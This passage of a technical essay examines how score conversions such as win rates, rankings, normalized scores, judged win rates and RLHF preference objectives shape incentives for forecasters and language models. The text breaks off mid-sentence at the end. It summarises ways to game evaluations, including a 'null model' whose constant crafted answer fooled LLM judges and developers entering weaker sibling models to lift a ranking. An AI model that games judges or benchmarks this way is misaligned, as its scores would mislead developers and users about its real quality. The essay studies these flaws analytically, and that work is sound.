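Researchers now often use SEEPS to evaluate AI weather models. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) uses it because ordinary error measures work poorly for rainfall and SEEPS discourages overly smooth forecasts. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) follows the version in WeatherBench 2, a benchmark for AI weather models, but counts a day as dry only if it had at most 0.1 mm of rain. ECMWF uses SEEPS to compare its AI model,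 AIFS, with its physics-based model.

Evaluating a model with SEEPS does not train it to forecast crossing points. There appears to be no published case of developers training an AI weather model on SEEPS or using it to select one. SEEPS would also be an awkward training loss. The score does not change when a forecast moves within a category, so its gradient would usually be zero.

AIFS learns by minimizing squared error, which rewards predicting the mean. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), it predicts more than 10 mm of rain too rarely, probably because this loss smooths its forecasts and its resolution is coarser. Optimizing for SEEPS would have the opposite effect in dry climates. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network, learned rainfall from satellite data by minimizing the continuous ranked probability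 score, a proper score that extends the Brier score to amounts (*Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, 2024).

*Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* (2025) is the closest known case of training on an equitable score. It trained networks to predict the rarest 5 percent of rainfall events with three losses: the log score, a version of the log score that gives rare events more weight, and a loss based on the Peirce skill score. The network trained on the ordinary log score matched the others on the Peirce score only after a search for the best probability cutoff for predicting an event. With the weighted log score, a cutoff near 50 percent worked best. This follows from the tilting formula, which turns a belief of 5 percent into a report of 50 percent if each outcome is weighted by the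 inverse of its frequency. Such a network can be good at deciding when to issue a warning, but users should not read its output as the chance of heavy rain.

SEEPS can also influence a model through the people who develop it. *Developments in precipitation verification* (Rodwell, 2011) describes how ECMWF used SEEPS to guide development and to compare a new version of its physics-based model with the old one from July to November 2010. The new version, which included several changes to how the model produced clouds and rain, scored better. Better physics may well explain the improvement, but the average SEEPS score alone can't distinguish that from a shift toward the amounts that the score favors in each climate.

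## Win rates, rankings and prizes among forecasters

A win rate ignores the margin by which one forecast beats another. On a yes-or-no question, the higher of two reported probabilities wins if the event happens, and the lower one wins if it doesn't. This holds for the Brier score, the log score and every other strictly proper score, so switching between them can't fix a win rate.

In the running example, the baseline is 0.1 and the forecaster's belief is 0.3. The forecaster expects a report above 0.1 to win 30 percent of the time, when it rains, and a report below 0.1 to win the other 70 percent, when it stays dry. So the forecaster has the best chance of winning with a report below the baseline, despite believing that the baseline is already too low. Every report below 0.1 has the same chance of winning, so 0.09 does as well as 0.

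A forecaster with belief q who knows the rival's report wins with probability q by reporting a higher probability and 1 − q by reporting a lower one. The better choice depends only on whether q is above one half, so it reveals nothing else about the forecaster's belief. Adding questions doesn't change this, because each question counts separately.

If the forecaster does not know the rival's report, the best reports are 0 and 1. Let F₁(p) be the probability that the rival reports less than p when the event is going to happen, and F₀(p) the same probability when it is not. Ignoring ties, a report of p wins with probability

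qF₁(p) + (1 − q)(1 − F₀(p)).

A rival with any skill tends to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, so F₁(p) is at most F₀(p). The chance of winning is therefore at most qF₁(p) + (1 − q)(1 − F₁(p)). This is a weighted average of q and 1 − q, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The forecaster can reach that maximum by reporting 1 if q is larger and 0 if 1 − q is larger.

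### Prizes for the best score

A prize for the best score on a single question creates the same incentive. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20 percent chance. By reporting slightly more than 0.9, the first forecaster would expect an 80 percent chance of winning.

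Most forecasters care about both their score and their rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled forecasters who are paid for a proper score and receive a bonus for doing best. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. Even a small bonus can make this worthwhile. In the example above, moving the report from 0.8 to just over 0.9 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01 and raises the chance of winning by 60 percentage points, so the move is worthwhile whenever the bonus is worth more than about 0.017 points of Brier score.

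When three or more forecasters compete on a single question, only the highest and lowest reports can win. A forecaster who reports 0.3 while rivals report 0.1 and 0.5 is sure to lose a contest for first place, even though the same report guarantees a gain under the competitive scoring rule.

### Total scores over many questions

Contests usually rank forecasters by their total score over many questions, which makes skill matter much more. Suppose one forecaster reports a probability r every day and another reports a lower probability b. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster has the better total exactly when the event happens on more than a fraction (r + b)/2 of the days. The table applies this to 100 independent days, each with a 0.3 chance of rain.

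| Report every day | Expected share of days won against the baseline of 0.1 | Expected Brier score | Chance of a better total than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.300 | under 0.01% |
| 0.09 | 70% | 0.254 | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.220 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 (honest) | 30% | 0.210 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.250 | 45% |

The honest forecaster loses on most days but nearly always has the better total, because each win is much larger than each loss. A forecaster who reports 0.2 is even more likely to win on the total, because that report needs rain on more than 15 days, while the honest report needs rain on more than 20.

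*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that this incentive can persist however many questions there are. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows the probability of every event, and the others know nothing and report 0.5. Suppose the informed forecaster's beliefs are all 0.9 or 0.1. Honest reports beat the others if the likelier outcome occurs on more than 70 percent of the questions. Reports of 0.7 and 0.3 beat them if it occurs on more than 60 percent, which includes some cases where honest reports would lose.

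The benefit is tiny, however. With 32 questions, the cautious reports raise the chance of winning from 99.92 percent to over 99.999 percent. A contestant might not bother with them, but if one did, the organizer would get much less accurate probabilities, since the expected Brier score would rise from 0.09 to 0.13.

A forecaster who is far behind has the opposite incentive. Bold reports worsen the expected total but make it more variable, which helps someone who can win only by luck. Monroe and colleagues show that two evenly matched forecasters will be nearly honest if each is unsure enough about how the other will do. Each forecaster's chance of winning then changes almost in proportion to their score on each question, so the rule for adding and multiplying by constants approximately applies. They expect this result to weaken with more competitors, because each forecaster then has to beat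 the best of the others.

Forecasters who all agree have a strong reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose 21 forecasters believe that the chance of rain is 0.3 on each of 100 days. If they all report 0.3, they tie, and each has about a 5 percent chance of getting the prize. If one of them reports 0.29 instead, that forecaster wins outright if it rains on fewer than 30 days, which has a 46 percent chance of happening. The change worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

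### How often the best forecaster wins

Even if everyone reports honestly, the winner of a large contest may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant had a typical error size, and their reports were randomly too high or too low by about that much. One-on-one, a contestant with a typical error of 0.10 beat one with an error of 0.15 in 78 percent of simulations and one with an error of 0.20 in 92 percent.

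Aldous then simulated 300 contestants with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The best forecasters made nearly the same predictions, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones had worse scores on average, but their errors were scattered, and a few by luck erred mostly toward what happened. When Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, with errors from 0.15 to 0.45, better forecasters won more often, but the very best still won less often than one might expect.

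The simulation probably overstates the effect because Aldous made the contestants' errors independent. People who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction, as Aldous acknowledges, so a real field would contain fewer lucky combinations of errors.

None of the simulated contestants tried to win. A perfect forecaster who did would have to report less accurate probabilities. If every true probability is one half, honest reports always have a total squared error of exactly 25, which is too high to beat the score of about 23 that Aldous estimates for the winner. If the forecaster instead moved each report 0.14 away from one half in a random direction, the total would be 23 or below about 0.2 percent of the time.

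### The impossibility theorem

A contest is strictly incentive compatible if reporting true beliefs always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can meet this standard if it chooses its winner by a deterministic rule, one without a lottery, however it adds up the scores.

The proof is a counting argument. Take a single yes-or-no event and hold the other forecasters' reports fixed. Under a deterministic rule, a report can win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it does not. There are infinitely many probabilities to report but only these four possibilities, so at least two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of them has no reason to report it rather than the other. The same argument works for m events, because the 2^m combinations of outcomes allow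 only finitely many sets of winning cases.

The theorem doesn't establish how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting, so honesty could still be nearly optimal in a large contest. It also doesn't apply to lotteries, which Witkowski and colleagues use to restore the incentive for honest reports.

### What contestants do

At least one contestant has won a prize after openly optimizing for winning it. In March Machine Learning Mania, an annual contest on the data-science platform Kaggle, entrants submit the probability that each team in the US college basketball tournament would beat each of the others. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

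Landgraf described the method in a Kaggle interview quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017). One model estimated each team's chance of winning each game. Another, trained on entries from 2015, predicted what the competitors would submit. Landgraf used both to simulate 10,000 leaderboards, then chose the pair of entries that most often put one in the top five, the prize-winning places. Landgraf estimated that the optimized pair had a 25 percent chance of winning a prize, compared with 15 percent for submitting the honest probabilities.

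Both figures come from Landgraf's own models, and part of the increase may be due to having a second entry. A single victory is weak evidence that the method works. Landgraf told Battelle that luck plays a big role in these contests, and estimated only about a 4 percent chance of finishing in the top three the following year.

Other entrants apparently gambled in simpler ways. Arfa (2015), whose team finished 79th of 341 in the 2015 contest, advised people to "gamble more" by adjusting the predictions for a few games by hand. Arfa said that most of the top and bottom teams had done this, but gave no count. Gambling should produce this pattern, since it makes both very good and very bad totals more likely.

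*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes both kinds of misreporting in a soccer forecasting contest at the University of York's mathematics department. MacKay was leading the 2010 World Cup contest with a few games left and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers', which the second-placed contestant had been submitting throughout, so MacKay had moved toward the nearest rival, as Monroe and colleagues' theory predicts for a leader. After the department switched to the log score, some players gambled everything near the end and finished on minus infinity.

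MacKay won in 2010 by 0.002 in average Brier score. MacKay estimates that the winner would need a margin of about 0.02 over the tournament's 64 matches for it to be nearly certain that they were also the best forecaster. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the first match so that contestants can't react to the standings, but a contestant who expects to be weaker than the field can still gain by gambling from the start.

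Related questions make gambling more attractive. If one election or war will decide many of the answers, a contestant can bet confidently on that event and gain on all of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites work by Sempere and Lawsen, who found that contestants can also improve their chances when questions are unrelated, for example by contradicting the other forecasters.

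### When exaggeration helps the average

An organizer who plans to average the forecasts may benefit when forecasters exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues discuss a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, *The wisdom of competitive crowds*, which models forecasters who share some information and each have some of their own. In that model, the average forecast was more accurate when forecasters competed to win than when they reported honestly.

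For example, three forecasters might start from a probability of one half and each see an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Honest forecasters would report 0.7 or 0.3, depending on their signal. If all three signals favor the event, the average report is 0.7, but someone who saw all three would put the probability at 0.93. The average is too cautious because averaging counts the three signals as one. Reporting 1 or 0 instead of 0.7 or 0.3 moves the average in the right direction.

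| | Honest reports (0.7 or 0.3) | Exaggerated reports (1 or 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score of each forecaster | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| Expected Brier score of the simple average | 0.188 | 0.160 |

Witkowski and colleagues reply that organizers don't have to use a simple average. Methods that push the average of honest reports toward 0 or 1 consistently do better in practice. In the example, combining the three honest reports with Bayes' rule gives an expected Brier score of 0.157, slightly better than averaging the exaggerated reports.

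Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a decision maker can also correct for exaggeration, and that one who doesn't will wrongly judge well-calibrated forecasters to be overconfident. The correction is easy in the example because the decision maker can still tell from a report of 1 which signal the forecaster saw. If forecasters hold many different beliefs and report only 0 or 1, nobody can recover the beliefs from the reports. Honest reports therefore seem better for an organizer who can combine them well.

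### Choosing AI forecasters

ForecastBench had 527 entries by August 2026, more than the contest Aldous simulated. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that a system from Cassi AI had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute interprets the results as parity because many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. Its test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far from significant.

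Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster's objection that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but Aldous's simulations support the general point. Luck matters less in ForecastBench than in those simulations, because some entries have answered up to 3,076 market questions instead of 100. The human forecasts in the comparison cover far fewer, only 57 resolved market questions.

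The leading margin is also small. By Dominus's figures, Cassi's system was 0.0047 ahead of the superforecasters in average squared error relative to the market's. According to MacKay, if two forecasters answer the same independent questions and typically differ by 0.1, luck gives the difference between their average scores a standard deviation of at most 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of questions. A gap of 0.0047 would be twice that limit with about 1,800 questions. Fewer might be enough if most outcomes were easy to predict, but more would be needed if the questions were related.

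An average margin and a ranking can also give different impressions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest between AI systems and professional forecasters. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was practically a tie (p = 0.935), but professionals took the first four places on the individual leaderboard. After the spring round, Metaculus had warned that comparing more individuals raises the chance that luck puts one in the wrong place.

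Selecting the top-ranked forecaster can favor bold forecasters even if no developer intends it. If a developer tests many versions of a system on a short list of questions and keeps the leader, versions with more variable scores are more likely to be selected than their average accuracy warrants. Public standings add a deliberate motive, since contestants can use them to decide whether to play safe or gamble. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, on August 20, 2026, 40 points ahead of the best human. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard during a contest.

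*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* finds it unclear whether language models already made the kind of consistent, confident bets that win contests, since their forecasts were not very consistent with one another. It recommends testing forecasters on several separate periods, so that one correct guess about a major event can't decide the ranking.

Choosing a system by the share of questions on which it beats the crowd would be worse. ForecastBench does not rank entries this way, but its questions can illustrate the problem. According to Dominus, half of its market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Suppose the prices are well calibrated and a program moves each one slightly toward the nearer end, for example from 0.03 to 0.02. The program would beat the crowd at least 95 percent of the time on that half of the questions and at least 50 percent of the time on the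 rest, so its overall win rate would be at least 72 percent. It would use no information beyond the price, and its expected Brier score would be slightly worse than the crowd's. A better-informed system that correctly raised a price from 0.03 to 0.10 would beat the crowd on only one such question in ten.

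## Win rates and normalized scores for language models

Most language-model benchmarks score answers instead of probabilities, so there is usually no stated belief to check and propriety doesn't apply directly. The equivalent requirement is that the behavior with the best raw score still gets the best score after the conversion. If it doesn't, a developer who trains or selects models on the converted score will favor something other than what the benchmark measures.

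### Rescaling for chance and for human performance

Random guessing gets 25 percent on a four-choice test and 50 percent on a yes-or-no test. To make such results comparable, evaluators often convert an accuracy s into (s − c)/(1 − c), where c is the accuracy of guessing. Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100 percent. Researchers who train agents to play video games similarly subtract a random player's score from the agent's, then divide by the gap between a human's score and the random player's. On this human-normalized scale, 100 percent is human performance and higher values are possible.

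Both formulas are linear, with constants fixed in advance, so, as with subtracted baselines, the behavior with the best expected raw score on a task also has the best expected rescaled score, even if it is behavior the evaluator may not want. For example, guessing still scores better than "I don't know" after chance rescaling, even though the rescaling looks like a penalty for guessing. On a four-choice question, a blind guess is worth 25 points on average before rescaling and 0 after, while "I don't know" is worth 0 before and −33 after. To change that, the evaluator would have to deduct points for wrong answers but not for missing ones.

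Rescaling changes how much each task counts relative to the others. A point of raw accuracy becomes 1.33 points on the four-choice test and 2 points on the yes-or-no test. Suppose a developer has trained two versions of a model on different mixes of data.

| | Four-choice test | Yes-or-no test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, raw | 80 | 70 | 75.0 |
| Version B, raw | 74 | 75 | 74.5 |
| Version A, rescaled | 73.3 | 40 | 56.7 |
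| Version B, rescaled | 65.3 | 50 | 57.7 |

The developer would release A if it used the raw average and B if it used the rescaled one. Neither choice is a mistake. Every average sets how much a gain on one task counts against a loss on another, and the raw average only seems neutral because it counts a point the same on every task.

With human-normalized scores, how much a point counts in each game depends on how far the human tester outscored the random player. If the human beats the random player by 10 points in one game and by 1,000 in another, 5 extra points in the first game count as much as 500 in the second. A weaker human tester would make each point in a game count for more. Because the scale has no upper limit, a single game in which agents far outplay people can dominate the average.

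Averaging raw scores can also give some tasks much more influence than others. In September 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a long-document leaderboard that averages five raw scores, as part of its HELM family of language-model evaluations. On one task, summarizing novels, the eleven models listed scored between 0.110 and 0.176, based on how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary. On another, answering questions that combine facts from several passages, they scored between 0.35 and 0.70. Going from the worst score to the best adds 0.013 to a model's average on the summarization task and 0.07 on the question-answering task. Llama 4 Scout had the best summarization score but ranked eighth overall.

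### Clipping, medians and ranks

Nonlinear conversions can change which behavior is best even within a single task. Suppose a model guesses on a four-choice test, and a risky change to its training is equally likely to raise its accuracy to 35 percent or lower it to 15 percent. The expected accuracy stays at 25 percent. But if the evaluator counts rescaled scores below zero as zero, the change raises the expected score from 0 to 6.7 percent, for the same reason that payments that ignore losses reward bold forecasts. Capping scores at human level, or 100 percent, discourages risk instead. An agent that always scores 100 percent then beats one that scores 50 or 200 percent with equal probability, although the second averages 125 percent without the cap.

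A median across tasks stops one extreme result from dominating, but it also lets a developer neglect the weakest tasks. A model that scores 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90 on five tasks has a median of 50 and a mean of 52. If the developer let the first two scores fall to zero to gain one point on the third, the median would rise to 51 and the mean would fall to about 40.

A harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, gives more weight to low scores than an arithmetic mean does. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long inputs, uses one to combine three category scores. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54 under a harmonic mean and 70 under an arithmetic one. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean hardly changed the ranking of 26 models, and none moved more than three places. The choice of mean therefore makes little difference when comparing those models,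 but it can still change the incentives for improving them. For the model in the example, an extra point in the weakest category raises the harmonic mean about nine times as much as an extra point in either of the others, while the arithmetic mean rises by the same amount whichever category improves.

With ranks, an improvement counts only if the model overtakes another model, so how much a one-point gain matters on each task depends on how close the other models' scores are. A model might overtake five others by gaining a tenth of a point on one task, but none by gaining ten points on another.

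### Mean win rate across models

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, argued that no single way of combining results could suit every purpose, but its leaderboard ranked models by mean win rate. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), HELM compared the models with one another on each of 16 core scenarios and averaged each model's win rate. Without ties, this gives the same ranking as a Borda count, an election method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. *InstructEval* (2023) criticized mean win rate for hiding how large the differences between models are.

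A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose the table has only models A and B, and A beats B on three of five tasks. Then a model C joins the table that is slightly worse than B on every task. C loses to A on the same three tasks as B and beats A on the other two. A's mean win rate stays at 60%, but B's rises from 40% to 70%, so B now ranks above A.

| | Win rate with A and B only | Win rate after C enters |
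|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| C | – | 20% |

Adding C moves B ahead of A, although A and B have not changed and C is weaker than B. B's developer could take the lead this way by also entering a slightly weaker version of B.

HELM's long-document results show that this can matter for real models. The table lists the five models with the highest mean scores and the mean win rate each would have among all eleven models, counting ties as half a win.

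| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72% |

Changing the metric would swap the models in second and fifth place. Llama 4 Maverick leads Gemini 2.0 Flash only because the comparison includes Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lower-scoring model that Maverick beats on all five tasks and Flash beats on four. Without Flash Lite, Maverick and Flash would tie at 69 percent.

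In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much adding models could change the ranking of the others on eleven leaderboards for language, code and image models. They ranked the top fifth of the models among themselves, then searched the other four fifths for the set of additions that would change that ranking most. On more than half of the leaderboards, they could move some model by at least half the length of the ranking. On one leaderboard, the additions reversed the order of about 40 percent of all pairs of models. These are worst cases, so ordinary additions should change rankings less. Rankings also tended to be less stable on leaderboards where the best models differed more from task to task.

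Zhang and Hardt connect this to Arrow's theorem in voting theory, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions if voters may hold any rankings. Mean win rate violates the condition that the order of two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two. But tasks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses HELM's results on the exam benchmark MMLU to study more restricted combinations and how they change when a few models are added.

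Averages of raw scores don't have this problem, but they depend on the scale of each task. Zhang and Hardt tested this by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shouldn't change which model is better at the task, but it shrinks the differences between scores, so the task counts for less in the average. When they could randomize nearly all of the answers on some tasks, they reversed the order of 54 percent of pairs among 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When they had to leave at least half of each task intact, they reversed 13 percent.

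Mean win rate has one clear advantage. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each model, how many tasks a developer would have to include in its training data to put it in first place, then took the median across models.

| Way of combining tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects and 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks and 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
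| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The likely reason is that when scores are averaged, a huge gain on one task can make up for deficits on many others, whereas under win rates a model can do no better than first place on any task. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task puts the model first on that task and leaves its other results unchanged. They also keep the competitors fixed, so their result does not cover a developer who enters weaker sibling models.

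Current leaderboards aggregate results differently. HELM's long-document and Arabic leaderboards, both from late 2025, use mean scores. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. MTEB, a benchmark for the numerical representations of text used in search, ranks by Borda count. Epoch AI combines results into a single scale for language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

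### Judged win rates

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard therefore use another language model as a judge. The judge compares the tested model's answer with a fixed reference model's answer to the same prompt, and the score is based on how often the tested model wins.

Suppose quality could be measured in points, and a model's answers are better than the reference's by 1 point on 60 percent of prompts and worse by 10 points on the other 40 percent. A judge who always picks the better answer gives the model a win rate of 60 percent, even though its answers are worse by 3.4 points on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). As with win rates for probability forecasts, only the sign of each difference counts. A developer who wants to raise the win rate should work on prompts where the two answers are close, because improving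 an answer that already wins, or one that will still lose, has no effect on it. If a dangerous error and a clumsy sentence each lose the comparison, they lower the win rate equally.

A judge's biases create further incentives. Judges on AlpacaEval tended to prefer longer answers, so a model could win more often by writing more. AlpacaEval's developers responded with a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were the same length.

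*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that this correction left other weaknesses. Its "null model" answered every prompt with the same specially crafted text. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, even though the attack did not use the benchmark's prompts. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the judge grades answers on a scale. Replacing comparisons with grades would therefore not have solved the problem, since the attack worked on the judge.

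A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles with AlpacaEval's method and concluded that results against one fixed reference are unreliable. It recommends tournaments in which models face many opponents. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that even advanced judges such as GPT-4 had this problem, and that an earlier attempt to fix it with six prompt templates helped little. It proposes cleaning the judge's training data instead.

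Cycles can appear even if every judgment is sound. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, nine tasks rank three models. Four tasks rank them X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X therefore beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five. If Y is the reference, X has a win rate of 67 percent and Z has one of 22 percent, so X looks far better than Z even though Z beats X on most tasks. A tournament avoids relying on one reference, but its results depend on which models are included. X and Y have the same mean win rate here, and Zhang and Hardt show that adding a fourth model can put Y ahead.

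### Should training maximize win rate?

Developers also use comparisons to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The language model then learns to give answers with high rewards, usually with a limit on how far it may drift from its original behavior. The reward model normally assumes that the probability of preferring answer y to answer z is

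σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

where r is the reward. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, it implies that they prefer A to C about 78 percent of the time.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can justify without further assumptions. They impose two conditions. If there is one prompt, one answer and one rival answer, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the answer. If the model, the rival or the set of prompts is a mixture, the evaluation must be the corresponding average of the evaluations of its parts. Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation meets both conditions exactly when it has the form

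average of h(probability that the model's answer beats the rival's),

where h is a strictly increasing function. The idea behind the proof is simple. Any model is a mixture of fixed answers, so the second condition reduces every evaluation to an average over single comparisons, and the first condition says what each comparison may contribute.

In the plain win rate, h leaves the probability unchanged, but the theorem also allows other choices of h. If h is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, each comparison contributes the difference between the two rewards. The evaluation is then the model's average reward minus the rival's, so it subtracts a baseline and preserves the margins. Suppose the points in the earlier example are Bradley–Terry rewards, so that people choose the better answer only with some probability. The log-odds version gives −3.4, the true average difference. The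 plain win rate is 44 percent, and it would still be 44 percent if the bad answers were worse by 100 points instead of 10.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, the same solution is best for every choice of h and against every possible rival. For any prompt, the answer with the highest reward has the best chance against any answer from the rival, so a model that could give that answer to every prompt would lose nothing by ignoring margins. The choice of h matters when better answers to some prompts mean worse answers to others, as can happen in a model of limited size. In that case, h determines how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another, much as a normalized score does between tasks.

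Optimization may matter more than the exact objective. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of preference data, using a judge model to supply the preferences and measure the results. RLHF did much worse than theory predicted. Across all versions of the objective and all strengths of the limit on drift, win rates against the starting model ranged from 34 to 70 percent, so some training runs made the model worse. Using the judge's exact probabilities instead of estimates did not reliably help. The training loss a run reached predicted its win rate, but the choice of h did not.

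Zhang and Ranganath found a different problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate, so they advise developers to choose checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

### Average satisfaction

The Bradley–Terry assumption is less plausible when users want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user has their own Bradley–Terry model and assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. A user who values one answer at u and another at v prefers the first with probability σ(β(u − v)), where a larger β means that users choose their favorite more consistently. They then ask how much average satisfaction a training method can lose compared with the best possible model.

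An example with β = 10 shows how the loss arises. Suppose 30 percent of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 70 percent value A at 0 and B at 0.1. B wins 51 percent of comparisons, so a model that maximizes win rate gives B to everyone. Average satisfaction is then 0.07, whereas giving everyone A would have produced 0.30. The win rate barely reflects that A's supporters care ten times as much, because a user's choice can't become more certain than 100 percent.

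Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues define

k = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 when β is 10. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited data. Their proof constructs a population in which every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, although one answer is k times as satisfying on average as any other. The data then contain nothing that would identify it.

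Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Without a constraint on drift, RLHF chooses the answer with the best win rate against the mix of answers in the comparison data, which amounts to a Borda count. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the model against an opponent that may adopt any permitted behavior, to find a strategy that no opponent can beat. For large β, the table gives the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average satisfaction each method achieves.

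| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and β²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exponential loss comes from judging answers mainly by comparison with a third one. With β = 10 again, suppose almost all users value answer A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and A and C at 0. The original model hardly ever produces C, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to, so only A and B are available. A is about 500 times as satisfying as B on average and wins 73 percent of direct comparisons with it. But the rare users who value B give it a slight lead against C, where B wins about 2.5 comparisons in 10,000 and A wins 2.2. If almost all the data are comparisons with C, RLHF gives B the higher reward and the model learns to produce it. Nash learning would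 choose A, because a model that produced B would usually lose to an opponent that produced A.

This case is extreme because C has to appear in the data about 21,000 times as often as A or B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparison data match the original model's answers. All of their figures are worst cases, so they do not measure how much satisfaction real users lose. The figures also depend on treating one person's 0.8 as equal to another's, which not everyone accepts.

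The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. The leaderboard fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, so the top-ranked model could in theory be about β times less useful on average than another on the list. Gölz and colleagues also worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking can depend heavily on which models are paired.

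The two theorems are compatible. Zhang and Ranganath show what an evaluation can use if it relies on preference data alone, and Gölz and colleagues show how much those data can leave out. They disagree about whether win rate should be the goal. Zhang and Ranganath's result that one model is best under every version of win rate assumes that a single reward explains everyone's choices, which is generally not true when users have different tastes. A developer who cares about average satisfaction therefore needs to know how strongly people feel. Under the assumptions of Gölz and colleagues, the developer could learn this by asking the same person to make the same comparison many times, since how often that person chooses each answer reveals the difference in value.

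## Standardized rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns directly from the converted score. GRPO converts each reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction preserves the incentive for honest reports, but the division can make a forecasting model badly overconfident even if the reward is a strictly proper score.

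### Policy gradients and group averages

Suppose a language model gives probability π(o) to each possible answer o to a prompt, and that answer earns a reward R(o). Training changes the model's parameters, and with them the probabilities, but leaves the rewards alone. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

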